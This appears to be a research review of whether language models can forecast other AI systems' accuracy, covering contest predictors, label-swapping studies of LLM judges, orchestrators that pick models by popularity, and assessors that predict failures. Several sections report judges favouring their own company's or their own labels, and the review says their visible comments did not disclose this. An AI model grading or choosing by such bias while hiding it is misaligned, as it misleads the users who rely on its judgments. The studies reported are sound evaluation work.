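| Haiku 5.5 | 18.5 | 0.63 | 3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 14.2 | 0.76 | 7 |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.1 | 0.76 | 7 |
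| Opus 5.5, benchmark named | 13.6 | 0.78 | 8 |

When the system's identity was hidden, Opus had only the sample questions and the remaining settings to go on, and its predictions were little better than always guessing the same value. Sonnet, a cheaper model from the same company, was as accurate as Opus. Haiku, the smallest of the three, was clearly worse.

Giving Opus the benchmark's name barely improved its estimates. Opus could still have been recalling a published results table, because the sample questions may be enough to identify a well-known benchmark without the name.

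A name also contains clues that require no knowledge of the system. "Mini" suggests a small model, "pro" a large one, and a higher version number a newer one. Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to such clues, the number of parameters where the name gives it, the maker and the release date. Unlike Claude, the regression learned from the scores of other systems. It ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, more than halfway from the release-date rule's accuracy to Claude's. Claude with only the name was still about seven points ahead (90% interval 6 to 13), so Claude had some information about individual systems beyond the form of their names.

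That information could be just an overall impression of how good each system is. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together, so a couple of numbers per system capture much of the variation. To check whether Claude's estimates contain more than this, Shan and colleagues fitted two such numbers, or factors, to each system's scores on other benchmarks. They predicted its accuracy on the target benchmark from these factors, then added Claude's estimate as another input. On 383 pairings, adding the estimate removed 42% of the squared error left by the factors (90% interval 29% to 52%). If predictions from the factors alone were typically off by 15 points, adding the estimate would reduce that to about 11. Estimates from GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon gave similar gains.

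This result may mean that Claude knows what particular systems are good at, beyond how good they are in general. Another possible explanation is that the factors were poor. Shan and colleagues had few scores for many of the systems, and the two-factor model explained only 22% of the differences between them, so Claude may partly have been supplying a better measure of general ability. When they fitted the factors to a fuller table of scores from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the model explained 39% and the gain from adding Claude's estimate was 32%, which is smaller but not negligible. It therefore seems likely that Claude knows something about specific systems, though how much is uncertain, and some of that knowledge could be memory of the results it was supposed to predict.

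### Systems and benchmarks newer than the model

All seven benchmarks behind the figures of 50% to 89%, and all the systems on them, came out before Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff in June 2026, so its training data could have included their results. The cleaner tests use systems and benchmarks that came out after the cutoff.

A predictor's advantage over the release-date rule shrinks for systems newer than its cutoff. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model with a June 2024 cutoff, was 21 points more accurate than the rule at ordering pairs of systems older than its cutoff, but 4 points less accurate for later systems. These figures weight every benchmark equally. If every pair is weighted equally instead, its advantage falls from 14 points to 3. Claude Opus 5.5's advantage fell less, from 16 points to 8, with a 90% interval of 5 to 12, on Epoch's table, which lists 44 systems released after that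 model's cutoff.

Missing knowledge may not be the main reason for the drop. The regression on name features has no training cutoff in this sense, and it lost about as much as Claude did, so the newer systems are also harder to order from their names, makers and dates. Their published scores on other benchmarks still ordered 83% of pairs correctly. For a system released last month, a few published scores are therefore a better guide than a language model's prediction from the name.

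Claude's remaining advantage on newer systems came from a crude ranking of Anthropic and OpenAI systems against those of other developers. Within either group, Claude did no better than the release date. Its lead over the regression was only three points, and the interval reaches zero. Sorting systems by developer may well be sensible when developers differ in strength, but a model could also do this based on reputation alone. That raises the separate question of whether language models are biased when they choose between named systems.

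Benchmarks released after the cutoff are harder still for Claude. On eight of these from Epoch's table, its estimates explained 49% of the variance between systems, but the systems' release dates alone explained 35%. Claude's estimates put only two percentage points more pairs in the correct order than release dates did (90% interval −1 to +6). The sample of benchmarks was small, and the prompts named each benchmark but showed no sample questions, which gave Claude less information than in the contest. Still, someone who has just built a new benchmark is in this situation, and Claude's knowledge of system names has not yet been shown to predict performance better than release dates there.

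Shan and colleagues also ran a pilot to test how accurate the estimates themselves were, using 13 pairings with systems released from June 2026 onward. Claude's typical error was 30 points, compared with 32 for guessing 50% every time.

### What the estimate adds to a predictor

In the contest, the estimate is useful only if it improves predictions that also draw on graded answers. Shan and colleagues simulated 90 runs of the contest on public benchmarks, switching on and off the two parts that use a language model, the accuracy estimate and a set of ratings of how hard each question is. The ratings contributed much less than the estimate.

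| Predictor | Brier score before any answers | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the target's own answers | 0.250 | 0.2020 |
| Full predictor without a language model | 0.250 | 0.2012 |
| With question ratings only | 0.244 | 0.1992 |
| With accuracy estimate only | 0.221 | 0.1941 |
| With both | 0.216 | 0.1924 |

The top row uses the simple forecaster's formula, which is Ergun and colleagues' method with a starting guess of 0.5, so the two approaches can be compared on identical cases. Counting answers lowers the contest score from 0.25 (always predicting 0.5) to 0.202, and everything else in the more elaborate predictor lowers it by another 0.01. Counting therefore accounts for about five-sixths of the improvement, and Ergun and colleagues' program does that arithmetic in about 13 millionths of a second. The language model does improve predictions on these benchmarks, but mostly at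 the start, when there are no answers to count. Its measured contribution may also be slightly too high, because Shan and colleagues used the same benchmarks to develop the predictor.

Shan and colleagues started their predictor from 50%, from Claude's estimate and from the target's true accuracy, and after about seven answers all three had almost the same error. With a good starting estimate, the error rose at first. The update formula can cause this. If a target's true accuracy is 70% and the predictor starts at 70%, a correct first answer moves the prediction to 76% and a wrong one moves it to 56%, both further from the true accuracy.

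A larger weight on the estimate would reduce this problem. In the simplest model, the ideal weight is the variance of a single answer divided by the mean squared error of the estimate. For a target with 70% accuracy and an estimate that typically misses by 17 points, this is 0.21 / 0.029, or about seven answers instead of four. But with a larger weight, a badly wrong estimate takes longer to correct, and some benchmarks had badly wrong estimates.

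Shan and colleagues kept 15 benchmarks out of development, eight of which named the systems. On these eight, the estimate made no measurable difference to the average contest score (a change of −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.009 to +0.007), but it had large effects in both directions on some benchmarks. Before any answers, it lowered the Brier score by 0.059 on BertaQA and raised it by 0.056 on EHRFlowBench. It helped on five of the eight and hurt on three.

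Some of the failures may come from what a benchmark counts as success. For EHRFlowBench, the data bank records whether seven agent frameworks completed a set of tasks with medical records. A model's prediction based on how hard the tasks are may be wrong about how often an agent will simply finish them. Ergun and colleagues note that on some benchmarks in the contest's data, the positive outcome is a successful attack on the system. On those benchmarks, a predictor that gives strong systems high scores could rank them backwards.

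### Comparing entries

During the contest, entrants could submit their code for trial runs on the hidden benchmarks. Ergun and colleagues had one such run, which scored 0.188, and Shan and colleagues' chosen entry scored 0.164. These two scores are not enough to conclude that the language model won.

AIMS draws a fresh sample of up to 1,000 responses for each submission, and Shan and colleagues' runs each covered only eight or nine pairings of a target with a benchmark. The achievable score depends heavily on which pairings are drawn. A predictor that knows a target's exact accuracy and assigns that probability to every question has an expected Brier score of 0.09 if the target gets 90% of questions right, but 0.25 if it gets half of them right. A lucky draw of very strong or very weak systems can therefore lower the score by more than any improvement in method.

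The 11 trial runs that Shan and colleagues report show how misleading this can be:

| Version | Runs | Before any answers | Contest score | After 31 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the accuracy estimate | 3 | 0.250 | 0.158–0.170 | 0.116–0.143 |
| With the estimate | 5 | 0.176–0.214 | 0.159–0.195 | 0.151–0.183 |
| With the estimate and question ratings | 3 | 0.156–0.207 | 0.130–0.181 | 0.126–0.175 |

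The predictor's average contest score was worse with the estimate (0.177) than without it (0.162). But the runs without it had probably drawn easier cases, because they were also much better after 31 answers, when the estimate has almost no influence. The last version of the predictor scored from 0.130 to 0.181 in three runs, a range several times as large as the language model's effect in simulation.

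The scores before any answers don't have this problem, because a predictor with no information assigns 0.5 and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any sample. Over the five runs with the estimate and no question ratings, the Brier score before any answers was 0.199 on 39 distinct pairings (90% interval 0.166 to 0.227), about a fifth below that baseline. The estimate improved predictions on 33 of the 39 pairings. This is the best evidence that the estimate works on benchmarks whose results the entrants had never seen, although the pairings came from only seven benchmarks and it made predictions worse on one of them.

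A proper ranking requires testing every entry on the same cases, and AIMS planned to use a common test set for the final evaluation. AIMS accepted entries until late November 2026, and no final ranking had appeared by 5 December. Competition organisers were due to present their results at NeurIPS workshops on 11 and 12 December.

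## Do the forecasts follow competence or reputation?

Claude's accuracy estimates depend almost entirely on the target's name, but that alone doesn't make them biased, because a name is evidence of ability. If systems with a certain name have usually done well, a forecaster who expects another good result is reasoning correctly. Relying on the name is an error only when the system's ability on the task differs from what its reputation suggests, or when the predictor has better evidence and gives it too little weight.

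Suppose a model's name justifies an initial estimate of 80% accuracy, and that estimate should count as much as four graded answers. If the model then gets only two of ten questions right, the estimate should fall to (0.8 × 4 + 2) / 14, or 37%. A predictor that still estimates 70% is following the model's reputation.

Researchers can separate the effects of competence and reputation in several ways. Hiding the systems' names, as Shan and colleagues did, shows how much a forecast depends on them, but it can't distinguish knowledge from prejudice, because a predictor with perfect knowledge of every system would also do badly without names. Swapping names is more informative. If the same material gets a different forecast under a different name, the name caused the difference, though whether that was a mistake depends on what other information the predictor had.

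Systems released after the predictor's training cutoff provide another test, because its training data may reflect their makers' reputations but not the systems' results. Claude's remaining advantage on these systems comes from ranking two developers above the rest, which could reflect either competence or reputation. The most direct test uses tasks where the more famous system performs worse, so that competence and reputation predict opposite rankings.

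### Choosing models by popularity

The best example of this last test comes from model selection. An *orchestrator* is a language model that splits up a request and picks another model for each part. Its choice implies a forecast, since it should pick the model it predicts will do best.

*Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (Smirnova, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) studies JARVIS, a program in which one model, the orchestrator, calls other models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and users can "like" them. The orchestrator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Smirnova and colleagues installed 26 candidate models for four image tasks and measured each one's performance. The orchestrator received descriptions of the candidates, including their like counts, but not these measurements.

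On each task's own dataset, the orchestrator chose the same popular model every time, and at least 87% of its explanations mentioned the likes. Smirnova and colleagues then removed the likes and download counts and ran the tasks again. The table compares the measured score of the model the orchestrator always or almost always chose with the candidates' average and best scores. Each task has its own scale, so scores are comparable only within a row.

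| Task | Average candidate | Chosen with likes | Chosen without likes | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning images | 30.1 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 32.0 |
| Answering questions about images | 23.8 | 40.6 | 40.6 | 52.6 |
| Detecting objects | 62.2 | 65.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Generating images | 33.1 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 35.1 |

The popular model scored above the average candidate on three of the four tasks, so choosing by likes was better there than choosing at random. But it was never the best candidate, and in captioning it was the worst of five. The largest gap was in answering questions about images, where another candidate scored 12 points higher and used only slightly more energy.

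Removing the likes made a real difference only in object detection. With the likes visible, the orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini, chose a model built on a 50-layer network every time. Without them, it switched to the 101-layer version, which was the best candidate, and explained that the 101-layer version generally performs better. The descriptions did not include this comparison, so GPT-4o-mini must have known it or inferred it from the numbers in the names. The likes, a cue to reputation, had clearly overridden better information that the model already had.

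Without the likes, the orchestrator's choices are not always reliable either. In captioning, it nearly always picked the "large" version of a model called BLIP, even though the "base" version scored higher (31.5 versus 28.6). It may again have been preferring the bigger network, a rule that worked for object detection but failed here.

These results come from one small orchestrator and mostly older image models. A stronger language model might have more information about the candidates. JARVIS itself may also account for part of the preference for likes, since Smirnova and colleagues say its default method prioritises the most-liked models.

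### Swapping the labels on finished answers

Most experiments that swap model names use language models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three then judged all 30 posts with no author labels, with true labels and with two sets of false ones. They picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness.

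The label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the post. Gemini picked its own posts as best 45% of the time without labels, 11% with true labels, and 51% when they carried Claude's name. Claude picked its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18% when they carried Gemini's name. The ratings moved much less than the votes, by at most 12 points out of 100. A small change in perceived quality can change which post comes first, so the votes exaggerate how much the judges' opinions shifted. The sample was also small, with only ten titles.

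The judges didn't ignore the content, however. When Claude's posts carried ChatGPT's name, Claude still picked them 54% of the time.

When judges see real model names, a judge may favour a name because of its reputation or because the name is the judge's own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed reputation from the comparison by never naming a model. Ten language models each chose sets of 20 story elements, such as events and settings, from a fixed list of 200. The same ten models then judged the sets, which contained none of their own writing that they could recognise. For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own sets with another model's set that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. They then described each set to the judge either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

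The label "your own" raised the average score by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the label "another language model". The true source made no measurable difference. All ten judges favoured sets labelled "your own", and six of them scored these sets higher, and sets labelled "another language model" lower, than unlabelled sets. In a second experiment with research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the feasibility score.

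So judges favour work they believe is their own, even when no famous name is involved. But this can't explain why Gemini marked down its own posts once they carried its name. Reputation is the more likely explanation, and Gemini may have learned it from what people write about the two models.

### What the models say about ability

A judge might also choose an answer because it believes the named model is more capable. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Value Leakage* by comparing judges' choices with the judges' explicit ratings of the same models.

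For each question in a file, the judge picked the best of four answers. All four came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the file labeled them at random as the work of two larger models, Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, and two smaller ones, Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. A judge that ignored the labels would pick each label 25% of the time. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, working as agents in their makers' coding tools, and each graded 2,500 everyday questions and 2,500 mathematical proofs.

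Both judges preferred answers labelled as coming from the larger models. Claude also preferred the labels of its own company, Anthropic. On the proofs, for example, it picked "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and "GPT-4o" 26%. GPT-5.4 preferred "GPT-4o" to "Claude Opus 3" on the everyday questions but treated them equally on the proofs. A third judge, from Alibaba's Qwen family, had no label of its own and favoured Anthropic's.

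Betley and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each of the four named models would perform on a wide range of tasks, on everyday questions and on proofs. They asked about each model separately, 100 times per question, and switched off reasoning to get intuitive answers. Both generally rated the larger models above the smaller ones, in line with their choices.

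On everyday questions, however, the two larger models' ratings contradicted their choices. Claude rated GPT-4o above Claude Opus 3 but more often picked answers labelled "Claude Opus 3". GPT-5.4 rated Claude Opus 3 slightly above GPT-4o but more often picked answers labelled "GPT-4o". Beliefs about ability therefore don't seem to fully explain the preference. Betley and colleagues suggest that some of it comes from favouring the judge's own company. This is more plausible for Claude, which showed the same tendency in their other experiments, than for GPT-5.4, which showed it only on this task.

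The contradiction isn't conclusive. The ratings were made without reasoning or a direct comparison, whereas the judges reasoned and saw all four labels at once. The same model could have formed a different opinion of GPT-4o in the two situations.

These ratings are nevertheless the closest thing to a forecast in the label experiments, and on everyday questions neither model rated its own company's larger model higher. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who asks a language model for a forecast, because a model that shows favouritism in its choices may not show it in its estimates. But the ratings cover only four old models, and Betley and colleagues did not compare them with measured scores, so we don't know how accurate the ratings are.

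*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) also found that language models' choices differed from their stated opinions. In one experiment, the models said they trusted humans more than algorithms. In another, they chose whether a human or an algorithm should make a prediction, and they chose the algorithm more often even when shown evidence that both performed equally well. When one predictor was stronger, the more complex model in each family was better at choosing it.

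### How far grading bears on forecasting

The label-swapping experiments test how judges grade finished answers, which is a different task from forecasting. If a judge can tell a good answer from a bad one, the name adds no useful information, and any effect it has on the grade is an error.

Relying on the name is more defensible when the judge can't tell which answer is better. If two proofs look equally sound, the one from the stronger mathematician is more likely to be correct. The judges had no reason to suspect that the labels were false, so some of their preference for the larger models could be sensible inference. Relying on the name still defeats the purpose of the test, because a strong model's bad answers would get extra marks for its reputation.

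A forecaster has no answer to look at, so a model's name may be its best evidence. Relying on the name distorts grading, but it can make a forecast more accurate. For example, Shan and colleagues note that a language model fills in missing benchmark scores better with real names than with anonymised ones. The sizes of the label effects in grading also don't carry over to forecasts, so a shift of 0.43 points in a score for story elements can't be used to estimate how many percentage points a forecast would move.

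The risk that a name will outweigh better evidence does carry over. To measure it, researchers could attach different names to the same record of graded answers and compare the resulting forecasts with the target's later results. A famous name should raise the forecast a lot when the record is empty but very little when it contains 30 answers. None of these label studies ran that experiment. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) provides the nearest evidence, showing that changing only an agent's displayed identity can change which agent's response an orchestrator acts on.

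### Learning who is reliable from results

Language models can also judge reliability from a record of past work. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model how several other models had answered five earlier questions. The model then saw their answers to a new question and had to answer it itself.

Giving the models a peer's record did not ensure that they used it. Zhou and colleagues trained small models with two peers, one always right and one always wrong. They then reversed the roles for the final question only, so that the peer with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that trusted the record would have followed that peer and failed. But when the peers explained their reasoning, accuracy hardly fell. For Qwen 2.5-3B, it went from 86.5% to 81.1% on mathematics and rose slightly on coding. The models had learned to judge the latest answers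 and mostly ignored the record.

Zhou and colleagues fixed this by splitting the task in two. The model first sees only the record and writes an assessment of each peer. It then receives the new question, the peers' answers and its own assessments, but not the record. With an added reward for naming the reliable peer, Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on both mathematics and coding rose from 86.5% to 100% when the peers explained their reasoning. The same reward without the split made the model worse, because it could guess the reliable peer from the latest answers.

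Larger models did not need this training. From the record, they identified the most reliable of four peers with over 85% precision, compared with 25% for random guessing. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the roles, the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40 points, which confirms that it was using its assessment of the peers.

However, the peers in these experiments were easy to tell apart. In one setting, a strong Google model worked alongside three much smaller ones, and in another, one peer was always right while the others gave deliberately wrong answers. Real systems are often closer in ability. If one system gets 75% of questions right and another gets 65%, the better one will be ahead after five questions only about half the time. They will be tied about a quarter of the time, and the weaker one will be ahead the rest of the time. With so little evidence, a predictor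 would be right to give some weight to the systems' names.

An orchestrator can also learn from the results of its own choices. In *SciOrch*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to split up science questions that included images and send the parts to any of 16 commercial models. They rewarded it only for correct final answers. On 240 test questions, the trained orchestrator averaged 55.2% over five runs, compared with 52.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model they tested on its own. The gain may come partly from splitting questions well and partly from choosing the right model.

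To see what the orchestrator had learned about the models, Guo and colleagues compared the model it used most in each discipline with the one that performed best there on its own. The two matched in six of nine disciplines. In physics, for example, the orchestrator sent 45.5% of its requests to GPT-4o, the strongest model there, and only 7% to the much newer GPT-5.4. An orchestrator that followed release dates or general reputation would probably have sent more requests to GPT-5.4.

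The orchestrator missed the strongest model in astronomy, chemistry and materials science. Guo and colleagues explain that it sends out parts of questions, and the best model for reading a chart may not be the best at answering the whole question. That is plausible, but their results don't test it. The six matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because four are in disciplines with 15 or fewer test questions (energy has three), and in earth science two models tied for best. The orchestrator also had written guidance about the models and an instruction to choose by fit, "not by model reputation", so it did not learn everything from results.

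Guo and colleagues also tested a router trained to predict which model's answer people would prefer. It scored 42%, about 11 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro alone. The router was at a disadvantage because it could read only text extracted from the images, but its low score is consistent with people sometimes preferring incorrect answers.

### Measured results in place of names

Hiding the names works well for grading. When Betley and colleagues told their judges to load only the columns of the file that were appropriate for a fair assessment, the label bias disappeared in Claude but not in GPT-5.4. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. These instructions matter because users can't count on the judges to warn them of the bias. Betley and colleagues found no sign in the judges' visible comments that the labels had affected a choice.

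For forecasting, hiding the name removes useful information, so adding measured results is a better remedy. Smirnova and colleagues replaced the language model's decision with a program that picks the candidate with the highest measured accuracy within an energy budget. With a large enough budget, the program came within half a point of the best candidate on all four image tasks, and it made each choice in 7 milliseconds instead of 4.5 seconds. The comparison favours this method somewhat, because the accuracy figures came from the same datasets as the test. Old measurements would be less reliable for a new kind of request.

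The alternative is to show the measurements to the language model and let it decide. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models pass parts of a task to one another, with different information about the others. They counted how often a model chose the peer with the best record on the relevant skill. A random choice among ten peers would select this peer about 10% of the time.

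| Information about the peers | Chose the peer with the best record |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Profile from developers' claims and public rankings | 7.5% |
| Summaries of past work by two other language models | 15.5% |
| Measured results, shown at the start | 20.8% |
| Measured results, available on request | 29.5% |

The models did only slightly better than chance when they saw just the names. The profile based on public claims, which is essentially written reputation, made their choices worse. Measured results improved their choices, especially when the models could look up the results while choosing. Zhou and colleagues also found that the record had more influence when the model consulted it in a separate step.

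Even so, the models passed over the peer with the best record about 70% of the time, although they could look up the measured results that determined which peer was best. They also chose peers from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as they would have by chance. Gao and colleagues can't tell whether this was favouritism, because models from different developers also differ in ability.

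Better choices did not improve average task performance, which was about the same whatever the models knew about their peers. One reason is probably that they seldom asked for help. When they knew only their peers' names, they asked between 0.02 and 0.41 times per task, depending on the benchmark. The peers' records were also based on few attempts. Claude Opus 4.7's score for following company policies, for example, came from 11 attempts, 9 of them successful. A success rate from so few attempts has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the peer with the best record was often not the best peer.

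## Can a model tell which questions another model will get wrong?

Even the best model for a job gets some questions wrong. Its overall record does not show which ones, so predicting them requires information about the questions. Most research on this problem uses assessors, which learn from a model's graded answers what its failures have in common.

### How to build an assessor

The builder first runs the target system on a few thousand questions and grades its answers. Each graded answer becomes one row of training data, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues describe as a question, a system and a result. An assessor for a single target doesn't need the description of the system.

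The next step is to turn each question into numbers. One way is to compute an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that a language model derives from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Another way is to rate the question on a set of scales, such as how much arithmetic it involves. A classifier then learns which numbers tend to go with success. Common choices are logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Builders can instead fine-tune (further train) a language model to read the question and output a probability of success.

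Finally, the builder tests the assessor on questions that were not in its training data. In an *in-distribution* test, these questions come from the same benchmarks as the training questions. In an *out-of-distribution* test, they come from benchmarks or subjects that were left out of the training data. Assessors usually do much worse on out-of-distribution tests, which are closer to real use because people ask models questions unlike those on any benchmark.

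Lexin Zhou and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2022. They used a small language model to predict where much larger ones would fail, so that a user could reject a question before running the large model. According to *100 instances is all you need*, this method could reject almost half of the questions that the larger models would get wrong. Rejecting half of all questions at random would do the same, so judging the predictions also requires knowing how many questions the method rejected that the larger models would have answered correctly.

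A builder has to repeat this work for each new target, and developers release new models constantly. *100 instances* (2024) tested a shortcut. It trained one assessor on the results of many older models, describing each model only by which of 100 reference questions it got right. To get predictions for a new model, a user only has to run it on those 100 questions. The assessor then predicts whether the model will get another question right, using the 100 results and a description of the new question, often its similarity to each reference question. The reasoning is that a model that failed the most similar reference questions will probably fail the new one too.

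On familiar kinds of questions, the shortcut was nearly as accurate as an assessor trained on the new model's own answers to 2,400 questions in one collection or 21,000 in another. Choosing the reference questions at random worked about as well as elaborate selection methods. But predictions were generally less accurate when the test questions involved a kind of reasoning missing from the training data, such as arithmetic. On some of these tests, even the assessor trained on the full set of answers did poorly, so collecting more answers from the new model would probably not have helped. Either the embeddings did not capture what makes questions hard, or the models' failures had little pattern.

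### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory*, which testing specialists developed for human exams, offers a more explicit account of why a test-taker fails a question. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each test-taker one number for ability and each question one number for difficulty, both on the same scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. If a model with ability 1 gets a question of difficulty 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(1)), or 27%. Here are the probabilities for two models and two questions:

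| | Question of difficulty 0 | Question of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model with ability 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Model with ability 3 | 95% | 73% |

Researchers find the abilities and difficulties by fitting the formula to a table of right and wrong answers. A question that nobody has answered therefore has no difficulty value, and the formula can't predict anything about it. For new questions, a predictor has to estimate the difficulty from the text. The linear logistic test model, an extension from 1973, does this by adding up the effects of a question's known features.

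The single scale is also a strong assumption. Under the Rasch model, if one question is harder than another for one AI model, it is harder for every AI model, as the second question is for both models in the table. In practice, the order of difficulty varies between models. One with broad knowledge but weak reasoning may answer a history question correctly and fail a logic puzzle, while a small model trained to reason at length may do the opposite.

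### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* deals with both problems by replacing the single difficulty rating with ratings on 18 scales. A language model assigns these ratings from the text of the question.

Eleven of the scales cover mental skills: attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming new concepts, picking out relevant information, monitoring one's own reasoning, knowing what one doesn't know, understanding other minds, and logical, quantitative and spatial reasoning. Five more cover knowledge of the natural, social, formal and applied sciences and of everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it, both of which make a question harder without requiring more skill. A further number, *unguessability*, is the chance that a guess will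 be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", and a written guide describes every level with three example questions. A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on these scales. Five people also rated a sample and resolved their disagreements. The rank correlation between their agreed ratings and GPT-4o's ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, depending on the scale.

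A target has a profile on the same scales. Its ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half of the questions right, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on every other scale. For example, the large open model Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If there were just four scales, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low, even though its abilities add up to more than the demands. The 15 models profiled had different strengths. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason step by step improved logical and quantitative reasoning even in small models.

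The study's main predictions come from assessors, since a classifier can learn how the demands combine. It compared three assessors and trained a separate copy of each for every one of the 15 targets. Two were random forests. One used only the 19 ratings, and the other used an older kind of embedding, made by averaging fixed numbers assigned to the words. The third assessor was an 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions. The table shows the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate targets.

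| Test questions | Rated demands | Embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| New tasks | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar tasks, predictions from the ratings were as good as the fine-tuned model's. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training took 4 seconds per target on a laptop, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model. On new benchmarks, predictions from the ratings were clearly better. This suggests that the poor out-of-distribution results in *100 instances* were at least partly due to the embeddings, and that the models' failures have a pattern.

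The embeddings' AUROC was 0.48 on new benchmarks and 0.40 with GPT-4o as the target, both worse than chance. The test procedure may explain this. When researchers hold out an easy benchmark, the remaining ones have a lower average success rate, so an assessor that gets no useful signal from the new questions will predict slightly too little success on them. Holding out a hard benchmark has the opposite effect. If researchers then calculate one AUROC from all the predictions, easy questions end up ranked below hard ones.

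The rated demands worked less well for the strongest targets. For OpenAI's reasoning model o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. The collection had few questions hard enough to make o1 fail, so an assessor had few failures to learn from. Today's leading models are far stronger than o1, so an assessor for them would need much harder questions.

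An AUROC of 0.84 also doesn't mean that the assessor can tell which of several similar questions a model will get wrong. The 20 benchmarks range from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, so an assessor that only recognised which benchmark a question came from would do better than chance on familiar tasks. Unguessability and task length probably help in the same way, because they partly reflect a benchmark's format. Knowing which benchmarks are harder is useful, but a user who always asks the same kind of question needs predictions that distinguish between those questions.

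### The cost of rejecting questions

Within a single benchmark, the results are much weaker. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built assessors for 41 language models on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each model, they combined four ways of turning text into numbers with three classifiers, which gave 492 model-assessor pairs. Most assessors did about as well as random guessing, and the best had an AUROC of about 0.7.

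Pacchiardi and colleagues tested how useful such predictions are by rejecting the questions that the assessor rates as risky and sending only the rest to the model. Rejecting more questions should raise the accuracy on those that remain. They call the largest share of questions that the model can answer with an error rate at or below the user's limit the *predictably valid region*. With a useless assessor, rejecting questions doesn't change the expected accuracy on the rest, so if the model gets 75% of questions right and the user needs 90%, the region is empty.

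A simple calculation shows how quickly the region shrinks. Suppose the model gets 75% of questions right, and the assessor's scores for successes and for failures form two bell curves of equal width. The user could then accept these shares of the questions:

| AUROC of the assessor | Accepted if 90% must be right | Accepted if 95% must be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 24% | 3% |
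| 0.84 | 65% | 39% |

The best pairs of model and assessor had large regions when the user could tolerate 20% errors, which is undemanding because the best model got 75% right without any help. The regions were much smaller at a tolerance of 10%, and below 5% they were close to zero with every assessor. They were smaller still when Pacchiardi and colleagues used the same assessors on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that was not in the training data. Different pairs did best on that benchmark, so results on MMLU-Pro were a poor guide to which pair would work elsewhere.

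These assessors used only embeddings and similar encodings of the text. Rated demands might do better, but the *General Scales* results come from a mixture of benchmarks, so they don't show how well the ratings would work within MMLU-Pro.

Pacchiardi and colleagues score the model and the assessor together because predictability alone isn't enough, since a model that always fails is perfectly predictable but useless. Raising accuracy isn't enough either if the remaining errors are random. In their example, a self-driving car that reliably fails to detect pedestrians at night can be safer than one that makes fewer mistakes at unpredictable times, because the driver knows when to take over. They also bar assessors from using the model's answer. This avoids running the model on questions it will fail and keeps persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor.

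### Hard for every model, or hard for this one

An assessor that correctly predicts a model's failure may have learned either that the question is hard for language models in general or that this particular model has a weakness that others lack. Both kinds of knowledge help someone decide whether to trust one model, but only the second helps them choose between two, since a question that both will fail is no reason to prefer either.

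Much of an assessor's success can come from recognizing questions that are hard for most models. Ge and colleagues' baseline for new coding agents, for example, did well using only other agents' results. An assessor for one model should therefore have to beat one that treats all models as the same.

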